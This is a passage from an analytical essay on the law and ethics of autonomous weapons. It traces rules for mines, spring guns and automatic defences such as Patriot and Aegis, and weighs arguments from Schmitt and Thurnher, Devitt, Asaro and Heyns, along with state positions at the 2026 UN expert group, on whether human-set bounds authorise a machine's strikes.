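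Parliament thus limited the place and the hours, presumably because someone breaking into a home at night is more likely to be dangerous, but the gun would still fire at anyone who triggered it. The offence still exists and can cover an anti-intruder device that works by gravity when someone presses on a wire, according to the Inner Temple Library's *Court of Appeal, Criminal Division* (2008). Iowa now has no exception for homes. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2013) makes it an offence to set a spring gun "in any place" if it is intended for a person and can cause serious injury.

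### Mines that break loose

Unlike a spring gun, which stays where its owner put it, a naval mine can break its cable and drift into a shipping lane. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking civilian vessels after the war ended. The states that met at The Hague regulated such mines in *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), conceding that they could not ban them.

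Article 1 requires an unanchored mine to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it, an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. Article 2 forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", so a navy can avoid this ban by claiming a second purpose.

Article 3 requires belligerents to take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. They must do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must warn shipowners and governments of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. Under Article 5, each state must do its utmost after the war to remove the mines it laid.

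The convention applies only if every belligerent is a party to it. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since, and that it effectively excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure rather than to contact. The article still concludes that the convention has shaped customary law.

A duty to warn can also make a state responsible for mines even if nobody can establish who laid them. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships.

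### Fences and timers on land

The main rules on land mines, short of a ban, are in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. It belongs to the UN convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. Article 3 makes each party to a conflict responsible for all the mines it uses. It forbids directing mines at civilians and requires all feasible precautions, taking into account a minefield's effect on local people for as long as the minefield exists.

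Article 3 also defines indiscriminate use as a kind of "placement". Soldiers who lay mines where they should expect excessive civilian harm break this rule when they lay them, even if nobody ever steps on one. A lawful placement does not become indiscriminate just because a farmer later wanders in, although the duty to take precautions continues. Under the Protocol, the decision to lay mines is therefore judged once, on a forecast of the harm, much as a commander has to judge a zone order.

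The forecast holds only while the conditions behind it last. Article 5 allows forces that lay anti-personnel mines by hand to maintain those conditions in more than one way. One is to put the mines inside a marked perimeter, protect it with a fence or other means, and have soldiers watch it to keep civilians out. The forces must then clear the area before leaving, unless they hand it to another state's forces that accept the same duties. Enemy action that drives them out suspends these duties, but they resume if the forces retake the ground. An enemy that captures the minefield must keep up the protections as far as feasible.

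The other way is to use mines with two mechanisms that limit their life. *Self-destruction* blows the mine up, and *self-deactivation* makes it inert by exhausting a part it needs, such as a battery. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With both mechanisms, no more than one in a thousand may still work 120 days after being laid.

Anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery must always have both mechanisms, because minefields laid this way can't be reliably fenced. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the Protocol requires similar features only "to the extent feasible".

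The Protocol makes an exception for mines that throw fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees. Forces may use them without fencing or timers for up to 72 hours, which is a long time to leave a tripwire, but only if the unit that set them stays in the immediate vicinity and soldiers watch the area to keep civilians out.

### Who fires a Claymore

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 goes much further, banning its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, even inside a fenced area. Members must clear mines already in the ground within ten years, unless the other members extend the deadline, and keep civilians out of the mined areas in the meantime.

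The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", so the legality of a Claymore depends on its trigger. A Claymore is a directional mine that a soldier can fire by remote command or rig with a tripwire. Human Rights Watch's *Claymore Mines* (2002) explains that the treaty permits it with a command trigger and prohibits it with a tripwire. Norway permanently modified its Claymores so that only a soldier's command could set them off. The explosive and fragments are the same with either trigger, but with a command trigger a person chooses when to fire and has a chance to see who is in front of the mine.

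Campaigners against autonomous weapons can find support in the Ottawa Treaty's ban on anti-personnel mines, but the treaty does not establish a general rule against letting a device trigger a death. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines, although their victims also set them off. Its preamble cites the people whom anti-personnel mines kill or maim every week, mostly civilians, and the harm the mines do for years afterwards. A state could accept these objections and still defend a weapon that switches itself off after ten minutes.

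| Device and rule | Place | Time | What sets it off | Ending the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring gun, 1861 Act | Inside a dwelling house | Sunset to sunrise | Anyone who touches it | No specific duty beyond the time limit |
| Drifting sea mine, Hague VIII | No set area | One hour after its layer loses control | Any vessel that hits it | Becomes harmless by itself |
| Moored sea mine, Hague VIII | Not off an enemy coast solely to stop trade | "Limited", with no number | Any vessel that hits it | Harmless if it breaks loose; removal after the war |
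| Fenced anti-personnel mine, Amended Protocol II | Marked and watched perimeter | Until the force leaves | Anyone who gets past the fence | Clearance |
| Anti-personnel mine with timers, Amended Protocol II | No fence required | 30 days, with a back-up by day 120 | Anyone | Destroys or deactivates itself |
| Command-fired Claymore, Ottawa Convention | No special limit | No special limit | A soldier | The soldier does not fire |

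The first five devices cannot distinguish a lawful target from anyone else, so the law restricts where they may be and for how long, and does not require a mine to recognise a soldier. None of these texts settles whether the person who laid a mine authorised the death of the person who later stepped on it. The drafters did not need to decide this to make a state responsible for its mines and require it to fence and clear them.

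### The mine ban after the withdrawals

Five European states have left the Ottawa Convention because of the threat from Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) dates the withdrawal notices from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to 27 June 2025, Finland's to 10 July and Poland's to 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, so Poland, the last of the five, left in February 2026. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, and *Landmines* (2026) counted 162 parties in November 2026.

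These states are leaving so they can have the weapons. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. All five states remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so any such mine will need either a watched perimeter or the two timers.

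Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention for the duration of its war with Russia. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the convention has no provision for suspension and that the other members rejected the move at their meeting that December. Human Rights Watch considers Ukraine still bound by the convention and reports that the country has since made and used anti-personnel mines, some delivered by drone.

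The United States never joined the mine ban. In December 2025 its defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic limits on American use and let senior regional commanders decide where to deploy "non-persistent" mines, which do not stay active indefinitely. Such a policy relies on a time limit to prevent harm, while the ban's supporters believe only a prohibition can do so.

Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, including at least 5,078 civilians. The figure includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, so it does not measure how well timers work, but it does show that devices can long outlast the circumstances in which someone judged them safe to leave.

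### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Unlike mines, automatic defences measure more than contact, and people usually stay close enough to switch them off. No treaty covers them by name, so the general rules on attacks apply. Their practical limits depend on the equipment and on whoever sets it up.

The Phalanx gun has its own radar, which searches for objects, tracks them and calculates whether they are approaching fast enough and on a course that could hit the ship. The crew sets the criteria, and in automatic mode the gun fires when a track meets them. It then follows both the target and its own shells to correct its aim. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, which leaves a sailor little time to do anything except stop the gun.

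Switching off an automatic defence such as the Phalanx, a ship's anti-missile gun, also carries risks. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. But in 1991 the Phalanx on another American frigate, the *Jarrett*, fired at chaff (metal strips meant to confuse enemy radar) and hit the battleship *Missouri*. In a 1996 exercise a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The two airmen ejected and survived.

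Aegis coordinates the radars, missiles and guns of larger warships and can hit targets at long range. Its crews write "doctrine statements", rules that tell the system how to respond to a detected object based on its speed, height, distance and identity. In the most automatic setting, Aegis can fire at anything that meets such a rule unless someone intervenes, though a separate switch blocks all firing. Such a doctrine statement is close to a pure zone order, although the zone usually moves with the ship.

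Because Aegis can fire at targets many kilometres away, its zone can include airliners. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain approved the shot after members of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the system's own data showed it climbing. Requiring a person to approve every strike therefore does not always prevent such errors, but automatic modes also carry risks, as Patriot batteries showed when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

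Patriot is a land-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies each object it tracks by features such as speed, height and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must order each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches at targets that qualify unless an operator stops it. Designers provided automatic mode mainly for ballistic missiles, which may arrive many at once and leave very little time to respond.

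### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

Early on 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They interrogated the track electronically and got no friendly reply. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

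The board blamed a combination of failures. The classification criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq might fire, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The battery was operating alone, with its communications equipment still in transit, and lacked some of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

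A person approved this launch, but the decision rested mainly on the software's classification of the Tornado as a missile heading for the crew's radar. The self-defence rules called for firing at such a missile, but for restraint towards an aircraft the crew could not identify. The misclassification therefore changed which rule the crew thought applied.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The US military's investigation found that the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written a history of autonomous weapons, the battery's launchers were on standby when a false missile track appeared. An officer ordered them to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

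If that account is right, the crew removed a working safeguard without realising it was the last one. People had chosen the settings that allowed the launch, but nobody had decided to shoot at anything when it happened.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It found that crews had operated a largely automatic system and had been trained to trust its software. This might have suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced about 41 false alarms, more than four for every real missile. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with better identification and links to other forces.

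Both official reports examined what had gone wrong with the target class, the settings, the training and the chance to intervene. Neither needed to say whether anyone had authorised the deaths. These are the right things to fix, but two crews could have identical equipment and instructions, and a person could decide to fire in one while the system fires without that decision in the other.

### Harpy's search for radars

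The Harpy travels to its targets, so it cannot stay within the area around a ship or base. The crew that launches it sets the area it will search. It can stay in the air for hours, and destroys itself if it finds no target before its flight ends. Its time limit is therefore much shorter and firmer than a mine's, though its search area may be far larger than a minefield.

It also has a much narrower class of targets than a mine. A child can set off a mine's pressure plate but will not produce the signal of an air-defence radar, and such radars are usually lawful targets. But the signal does not show what is next to the radar. A radar on a hospital roof may transmit exactly as it would in open desert, so before launch the attacker has to consider where enemy radars are likely to be and what else might be there.

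The original Harpy is a fire-and-forget weapon, so no operator can call it back if an ambulance pulls up beside the radar. Only the enemy's radar crew can stop the attack, by switching off their transmitter. A later relative, the Harop, carries a camera and a data link that let an operator choose a target or abort the attack.

### South Korea's sentry guns

The sentry guns that South Korean firms built in the 2000s are the closest devices to a spring gun with a camera. Samsung Techwin designed the SGR-A1 for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It combines cameras and heat sensors with a machine gun, can challenge an intruder for a password, and was tested near the border in 2010.

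It is uncertain whether the SGR-A1 can fire without a person's approval. Early press reports described an automatic mode, but a company spokesman said in 2010 that the guns could not fire automatically at what they detected. The two claims may refer to different versions, or one may refer to what the gun can do and the other to what the army lets it do. There is no well-documented case of an SGR-A1 shooting anyone on its own.

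A rival firm, DoDAAM, was more open about its Super aEgis II turret. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original design could fire by itself, but that customers had asked for safeguards. An operator now had to enter a password before it could fire.

An automatic gun in the DMZ would put few civilians at risk, because both sides keep almost all of them out, much as a fence does around a minefield. But not everyone who crosses is attacking. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier got over the fences unnoticed and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. A gun that fired at anyone moving south would have treated him as an enemy, whereas a guard could have asked him what he wanted.

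South Korea has not joined the Ottawa Convention, but joining would probably not stop it from using an automatic sentry gun. The convention defines a mine as a munition that a person or vehicle causes to explode, so a machine gun does not count. The convention would prohibit South Korea from rigging a Claymore to a tripwire, but not from using a camera to trigger a machine gun against the same person.

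## The view that setting the bounds authorises every strike within them

Some military lawyers would say that an officer who switched a sentry gun to automatic and went to bed had already made the decision that mattered, and they would say the same of the commander at the bridge. On this view, the zone order authorises every strike that fits its terms. If a strike kills a tank crew at 09:40, their deaths result from a human decision, which the commander made before 06:00, when there was time to think about it.

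### The decision to deploy

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) set out the legal case at length in *Out of the Loop*. Both taught law at the US Naval War College, and they were answering Human Rights Watch, which had just called for a ban on autonomous weapons. They accept one premise behind such calls, that for the foreseeable future a machine is unlikely to be able to judge how much civilian harm a military advantage is worth, or how much doubt about a target is too much. But they argue that people can make these judgements before launch and turn them into numbers that the weapon's software can check.

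At the bridge, the commander might decide that destroying one tank justifies some risk to a passing motorcyclist, but not to a bus full of people. A staff officer could then instruct the munition to break off if its camera detects any unarmoured vehicle longer than eight metres within sixty metres of the target. The commander has already weighed the lives against the military advantage, so the munition only has to measure lengths and distances. Schmitt and Thurnher compare such settings to rules of engagement, because a force can make them stricter than the law requires. They expect forces to make them stricter, since nobody will be there to catch a mistake.

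For Schmitt and Thurnher, the decisive moment is when the commander orders the weapon into battle. The commander has to understand its range and blast radius, and also the values embedded in its settings. A commander who can't adjust those settings has to judge whether the weapon would act lawfully with them in that particular place. The legal test is then whether the decision was reasonable, which depends on how much of the scene the weapon could assess and how accurately, how quickly the scene was changing, and whether the settings allowed for doubt. They concede that the decision generally becomes less reasonable as time passes after the last human input. A commander who expects jamming should treat the launch as the last chance to exercise judgement.

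They also deny that autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame. If someone sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters into a place where the two mix, that person has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so has a superior who ordered it. They would hold designers liable only if the designers had built the weapon to commit war crimes.

The crane driver's case showed that liability does not establish authorisation. But Schmitt and Thurnher describe a commander who, besides being liable, has considered a kind of strike, decided what would make it acceptable and accepted the remaining risk. That is most of what a commander does when approving a single strike. The argument works only while people make the judgements and the machine only measures. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge this by limiting their conclusion to a world without dramatic improvements in artificial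 intelligence.

### Where the targeting process puts approval

Cherry and Johnson, who compare autonomous weapons to a Marine platoon, place the commander's decision within the six-phase procedure that US joint forces use to choose targets. The phases can overlap. First, the commander sets the aims. The staff then identify possible targets, check that they are lawful, match weapons to them and estimate the civilian harm. In phase four, the commander applies the proportionality rule and approves, rejects or changes the planned attacks. Units plan and carry out the attacks in phase five, and the staff assess the results in phase six.

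Cherry and Johnson say that an approval in phase four lasts only as long as the attack continues to satisfy the proportionality rule, up to the moment it happens. If new information about civilians arrives, the commander and subordinates must take account of it. This is a safeguard with gunners at the bridge, but if the munitions have no radio link, headquarters may learn in time that a school is evacuating across the bridge and still be unable to stop the attack.

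The procedure also has a separate track for unexpected targets. A unit that comes across one has to locate and track it, confirm that it is a lawful target, choose a weapon, estimate the civilian harm and get approval from the commander responsible at that level. A tank that was forty kilometres away when the zone order went out looks much more like an unexpected target than a planned one, so under the ordinary procedure someone would normally approve the strike on it.

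Cherry and Johnson say that whether a weapon may perform some or all of these steps depends on whether its makers designed it to do so, whether it passed testing and certification, and whether it complies with the law. They also see no legal objection to a weapon that assesses which precautions are feasible, provided that the commander is reasonably certain it can. This goes well beyond Schmitt and Thurnher's munition, with its figures of eight and sixty metres. A commander who relies on the weapon's assessment still makes a judgement, but about the weapon rather than the attack, which is more like appointing a subordinate than deciding on a strike.

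They set one limit that would keep zone orders from becoming routine. The law forbids using an autonomous weapon if the commander has a human-controlled one that would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and without undue risk to friendly forces.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy comes close to this view without quite adopting it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a 2018 paper for the GGE, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Appropriate judgment could therefore mean approving each shot in one case and setting the bounds in another.

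America's allies have been no more exact. According to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website for military professionals, British doctrine refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Whether a zone order meets these standards depends on who decides what is appropriate.

The directive is more definite about time and place. The 2012 text, which Schmitt and Thurnher reproduce, required a weapon to complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with what the commander and operator intended. The 2023 text extends this requirement to the geographic area. A weapon that cannot keep to these limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If the enemy were jamming its radio, a munition still circling the bridge at noon could not get that input and would have to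 end the engagement.

Another clause of the 2012 text bars drones with semi-autonomous weapons from starting to select their own targets if they lose their communications link, so losing the link cannot turn a guided approach into a zone order.

Weapons that do select their own targets face an additional review. In 2012 the department exempted a few uses, mainly supervised defences of manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, so long as the weapons did not select people as targets. For lethal weapons outside the exemptions, three senior officials had to approve the weapon before formal development and again before it entered service. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said the revised directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Reviewers approve a type of weapon for a type of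 use, but the commander still gives each zone order.

That commander has a duty of appropriate care. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the department's own news report, notes that the revised directive kept this duty for everyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of an autonomous weapon. The directive refers to authorising the *use of the weapon*, and it does not follow that these people authorise whatever the weapon hits.

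The 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend as targets. Decoys or "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" can cause one. The strike on the repair firm's crane seems to qualify, since the commander never intended to attack cranes. On this definition, a weapon can operate within all its settings and still do something its operators did not intend, so American policy only partly supports the claim that setting the bounds authorises every strike within them.

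The 2023 text may soon change. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest revision. On 5 June the president issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no new version had appeared in public by the start of December. The 2023 text is therefore probably still in force, although the department could have circulated a revision without publishing it.

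Outside experts disagree about how much to change the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, recommends tighter definitions and little else. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the directive treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring in the planning tools that propose zones. It is hard to see how anyone could judge a zone order properly without considering the software that drew the zone.

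### What governments said in September 2026

At the GGE's session from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegates argued over a draft paragraph on how people exercise control over these weapons. Ireland wanted people to "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Several states defended judgement exercised in advance, according to an unofficial automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

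Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive in seconds and no operator could intervene meaningfully in that time. In Singapore's view, requiring control throughout the operation would contradict the idea of autonomy. The delegate added that the legal test is what effects an attacker could anticipate, and that it does not require perfect prediction.

This is a good argument about air defence, but it does not carry over easily to the bridge, because somebody could look at a video feed during the six hours. A commander who chooses not to provide a feed needs a different reason, such as jamming or a shortage of operators, both of which Schmitt and Thurnher mention.

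Canada was more cautious. Its delegate described judgement as the human role in determining what is needed to keep an attack's anticipated effects lawful. People could exercise the resulting control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. On this position, the bounds can be enough, but someone has to decide that they are. A Canadian commander could then settle everything before 06:00 if the road was closed and the countryside empty, but might need to keep watch if it was market day.

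Israel's delegate said that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. Schmitt and Thurnher make the same argument, but Israel went further. It objected to a draft requirement that people determine, from the anticipated effects, that a use will comply with the law. It feared that this would mean a separate determination for each use, which it said IHL does not require. The draft also restricted weapons from modifying their own missions without a human's authorisation, and Israel proposed to restrict only modifications that would violate IHL.

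With those two changes, Israel's position no longer addresses authorisation. A system could move its own rectangular zone to the ford and destroy a tank there without breaking any rule of IHL, even though no human had authorised a strike there.

Türkiye's phrase about mission parameters "previously authorized by a human being" is narrower than it sounds. In the United Nations transcript of a later meeting, the delegate applied it to one paragraph of the text, saying that the paragraph should not rule out functions within such parameters, "including for self-protection and navigation". Most people would accept a drone navigating without human approval. Türkiye also said that nothing in the text should require constant direct human control, but it did not explicitly say that authorising the parameters authorises each death.

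Norway and Pakistan answered these arguments in the same debate. Norway's delegate agreed that a determination before activation can be enough, but said it will not always be, because Article 57's duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. He denied that this means constant control. If the law calls for a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply it to the weapon then.

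Pakistan's delegate made the sharper objection that a state could meet its obligation by forecasting in good faith that a weapon would comply, whether or not it could restrain the weapon afterwards. "Care is a standard of conduct", she said, whereas capacity is an ability to act. Schmitt and Thurnher could reply that a commander who gives up the ability to intervene without good reason has not taken reasonable care. This seems right, but they would then concede that setting the bounds is sometimes not enough.

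### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how a commander could make a decision good enough to cover strikes hours or weeks later. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, starts from the trouble people have in supervising machines that act much faster or much slower than they do. People cannot follow a swarm's split-second reactions or stay alert through weeks of an undersea patrol. She therefore proposes that commanders think through their decisions beforehand and record them in an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide.

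The process would run roughly as follows.

1. The commander assembles lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They collect what is known about their own forces, the enemy, the weather and the ground, and build a digital copy of the battlefield.
2. They rehearse the mission at a speed that people can follow, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones. Existing war-gaming software can also corrupt sensor readings or delay messages, to show what happens when information is bad.
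3. From the rehearsals they settle which conditions should trigger which actions, and what the system may not do.
4. They write the directive. It covers the system's abilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it assumes, the missions it permits, the legal rules, the commander's aims and appetite for risk, and the division of responsibility between manufacturer and commander. A commanding officer signs it.
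5. In the field, the system compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the actions laid down for them.
6. When communications resume, the commander receives a record of what happened, and the team uses it to prepare the next directive.

Devitt claims that if a use of an autonomous weapon is justified, it ought to have a directive that sets out the justification. She does not endorse any particular weapon. Her less controversial examples include robots that search for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

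The medical comparison is most useful for judging the quality of the decision. A patient's directive carries more legal weight if she understood her options and discussed them with doctors over time than if she had one hurried conversation. Devitt applies the same test to commanders. A commander who was given only some of the facts, because somebody wanted a particular answer, has not decided freely enough to be morally responsible for the decision. By that standard, an officer who accepts a software-drawn zone in a few seconds has hardly authorised the strikes that follow.

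Devitt admits, citing extensive evidence, that advance directives in medicine do not lead to the outcomes that matter, because clinical conditions change quickly and no conversation covers every turn an illness can take. She argues that autonomous systems are different because their makers can restrict them to a few functions that people can plan for, and because they cannot change their minds as a patient can. But those restrictions apply only to the machine, and the plan can still fail because of what the enemy or civilians do.

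The comparison fails because the people at risk haven't consented. A patient's directive has authority because it concerns her own body, but the commander signs for other people's bodies, and neither the tank crew nor the crane driver has agreed to anything. To the related worry that commanders who sign are in no danger themselves, Devitt answers that they risk blame and moral injury (lasting distress over having done wrong). That risk may make them careful, but it doesn't give them a patient's right to decide.

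A commander's power to order attacks on enemy soldiers comes from the state and the law of war. Nobody asks for the crew's consent before aimed fire either, so the lack of consent is not a special objection to zone orders. It does mean that their defenders cannot claim the moral standing of the medical directive and must rely on the commander's existing authority.

The two kinds of directive also differ in who or what applies them. In hospital, doctors and relatives read the patient's document. If it says "no breathing machine" and she needs one for two days after a routine operation, they can ask whether she meant that. In Devitt's scheme, the autonomous system matches the scene to the directive. Devitt recognises that orders to human subordinates leave room for interpretation, and expects directives for machines to spell out many more options.

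More scenarios help only if the system can identify which one it is in. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that reports 95 per cent confidence that an enemy truck is in front of it. The figure measures how well the object matches the robot's model, and the object may be a cardboard cut-out made to fool it. A directive can require a weapon to hold fire whenever the scene fits none of its scenarios, and that would be the sensible default. That rule cannot help when the wrong scenario appears to fit, as with the crane.

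### A weapon that chooses

Although an arrow may miss, the archer has chosen its target. But if two tanks enter the rectangle and only one munition is left, software chooses which crew dies, and the commander may never find out why. A critic can accept all the planning in Devitt's scheme and still object that such a weapon is not a mere instrument of the person who launched it. The GGE's chair made a similar distinction in September 2026 when he recorded how the group understood its working definition. According to the United Nations transcript, he distinguished between a formation that people have identified and a class of targets "within which the system itself determines" what to engage.

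Defenders of zone orders can reply that a human has authorised the strike whether or not the munition counts as an agent. If it is an agent, like a gunner, the commander has delegated a choice to it, as commanders always have, and nobody thinks a gunner's choice of tank cancels the commander's authorisation. If it is not an agent, its "choice" is only the result of settings that people gave it, so the strike can be attributed only to those people.

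The first half of this argument is weak, because a gunner, unlike the munition, can recognise the crane and hold his fire. The second half is better, because ranking sensor readings against a stored description does not give a munition purposes of its own, and it would be odd to say that the munition authorised the strike. But perhaps nobody authorised it, as when the Patriot battery fired on Lieutenant White's jet after an officer had apparently meant only to ready the launchers.

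The commander at the bridge has a stronger claim to have authorised the strikes than that officer, because the commander decided that there should be strikes and described what they should hit. How much a commander can authorise by describing targets depends on how closely the munition follows the description. A Harpy crew can consult a list of radar types and know fairly well what the weapon will attack. If software has learned to recognise tanks from images, nobody wrote out the criteria, and the commander may know only how often it made mistakes in tests.

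"Within the bounds" can therefore mean two things. If the bounds are the munition's settings, the commander authorised the attack on the crane, though he would have refused if asked. If they are the commander's own description, enemy tracked armoured vehicles, the strike on a tank is authorised and the strike on the crane is a mistake, for which the commander may still have to answer. The second reading is much easier to defend, but accepting it means giving up the claim that every strike within the machine's limits has human authorisation. Schmitt and Thurnher do not have to choose, because their test is whether the deployment was reasonable, and a commander can reasonably deploy a weapon that will occasionally hit a crane.

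## The view that authority to kill cannot pass to a machine

Suppose the munition at the bridge correctly identifies an enemy tank, strikes it at 09:40 with no civilian nearby, and kills three soldiers whom the law of war allowed the brigade to kill. Schmitt and Thurnher would find nothing wrong with this. Asaro (2012), a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would object, on the argument of *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, because nobody had considered whether to kill those three people or even knew they were there. He thinks this objection would hold however accurate the weapon became.

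His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Killing a person in war is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless a human has made an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake, in each use of force.
3. A machine cannot make that decision, because applying the law takes interpretation and judgement.
4. A commander may pass the decision only to someone who can bear responsibility for it, and must then oversee that person.
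5. A machine cannot bear responsibility.
6. The authority to start using lethal force therefore cannot legitimately pass to a machine.

Asaro illustrates how much interpretation the law needs with the ICRC's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by joining in the fighting. The act must be likely to do enough harm, do it directly, and support one side against the other. A villager who shoots at soldiers to stop them from unlawfully killing his family keeps his protection because he is defending his family rather than helping the enemy, but a thermal camera would show only a man firing a rifle at soldiers.

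This is a good objection to a weapon that targets people, but it is weaker at the bridge, where an enemy tank is a military objective whatever its crew intend. The commander still has to weigh the risk to civilians, and Schmitt and Thurnher would have him do so in advance and turn the result into distances that software can measure. Asaro replies that the law requires deliberation, not a calculation, and that the act of weighing partly settles how much each side is worth. But the commander did deliberate before 06:00, though not about this tank, so the dispute is over whether the law or morality requires a decision for each use of force.

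The law of war does not obviously require a decision about each enemy soldier. An artillery battery may shell a barracks at night without anyone considering the men asleep in it individually, and none of them has a right to a hearing first. Asaro draws on due process, meaning the right to question a rule and how officials apply it, but that right applies in courts and policing far more than on the battlefield. He could answer that somebody decided to shell that particular barracks that night, whereas the commander at the bridge decided only to destroy any enemy tank that turned up.

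Even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, Asaro would have it advise while the soldier decides. Software that is better at spotting civilians could warn the soldier, for example. That could work for a munition that circles for six hours, provided it has a radio link, but not for the Phalanx, whose crew have only seconds. He leaves open whether a treaty should exempt borderline cases such as defences against ballistic missiles. Exempting them would do little to weaken his principle where the target is a missile with nobody in it.

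### Justifying force against each person

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented the argument to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. He asked whether a machine should decide to kill anyone, including enemy fighters, whereas most legal objections to autonomous weapons concern the safety of civilians. He held that if a machine should not make that decision, no level of technical competence could outweigh the objection. In his view, a human being "somewhere" must decide to use lethal force and so take responsibility for each life lost.

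The requirement of a human being "somewhere" is weaker than Asaro's. The commander who signs the zone order meets it, but it is more doubtful that he has taken responsibility for each life lost, since he may never learn that there were three people in the tank.

Heyns also feared losing soldiers who do more than the law requires, by showing mercy or refusing an order. He suggested that states banned landmines partly because machines held power over life and death. This is hard to reconcile with the Ottawa Convention's preamble, which focuses on the people mines kill and maim. His recommendations to the UN Human Rights Council were more cautious than his principle. He asked for national moratoria until states agreed on a framework, and accepted that some uses might comply with the law, such as a weapon used on a traditional battlefield only to return fire.

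Under human rights law, a state that uses lethal force outside the fighting has to justify it for each individual, normally by showing that the person posed a threat to life that nothing milder could stop. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy, calls this the need to individuate force. This requirement leaves almost no room for an order to shoot whoever fits a description. The law of war, by contrast, lets soldiers attack some people and objects because of the category they belong to, and to that extent Brehm accepts that an autonomous weapon could be lawful.

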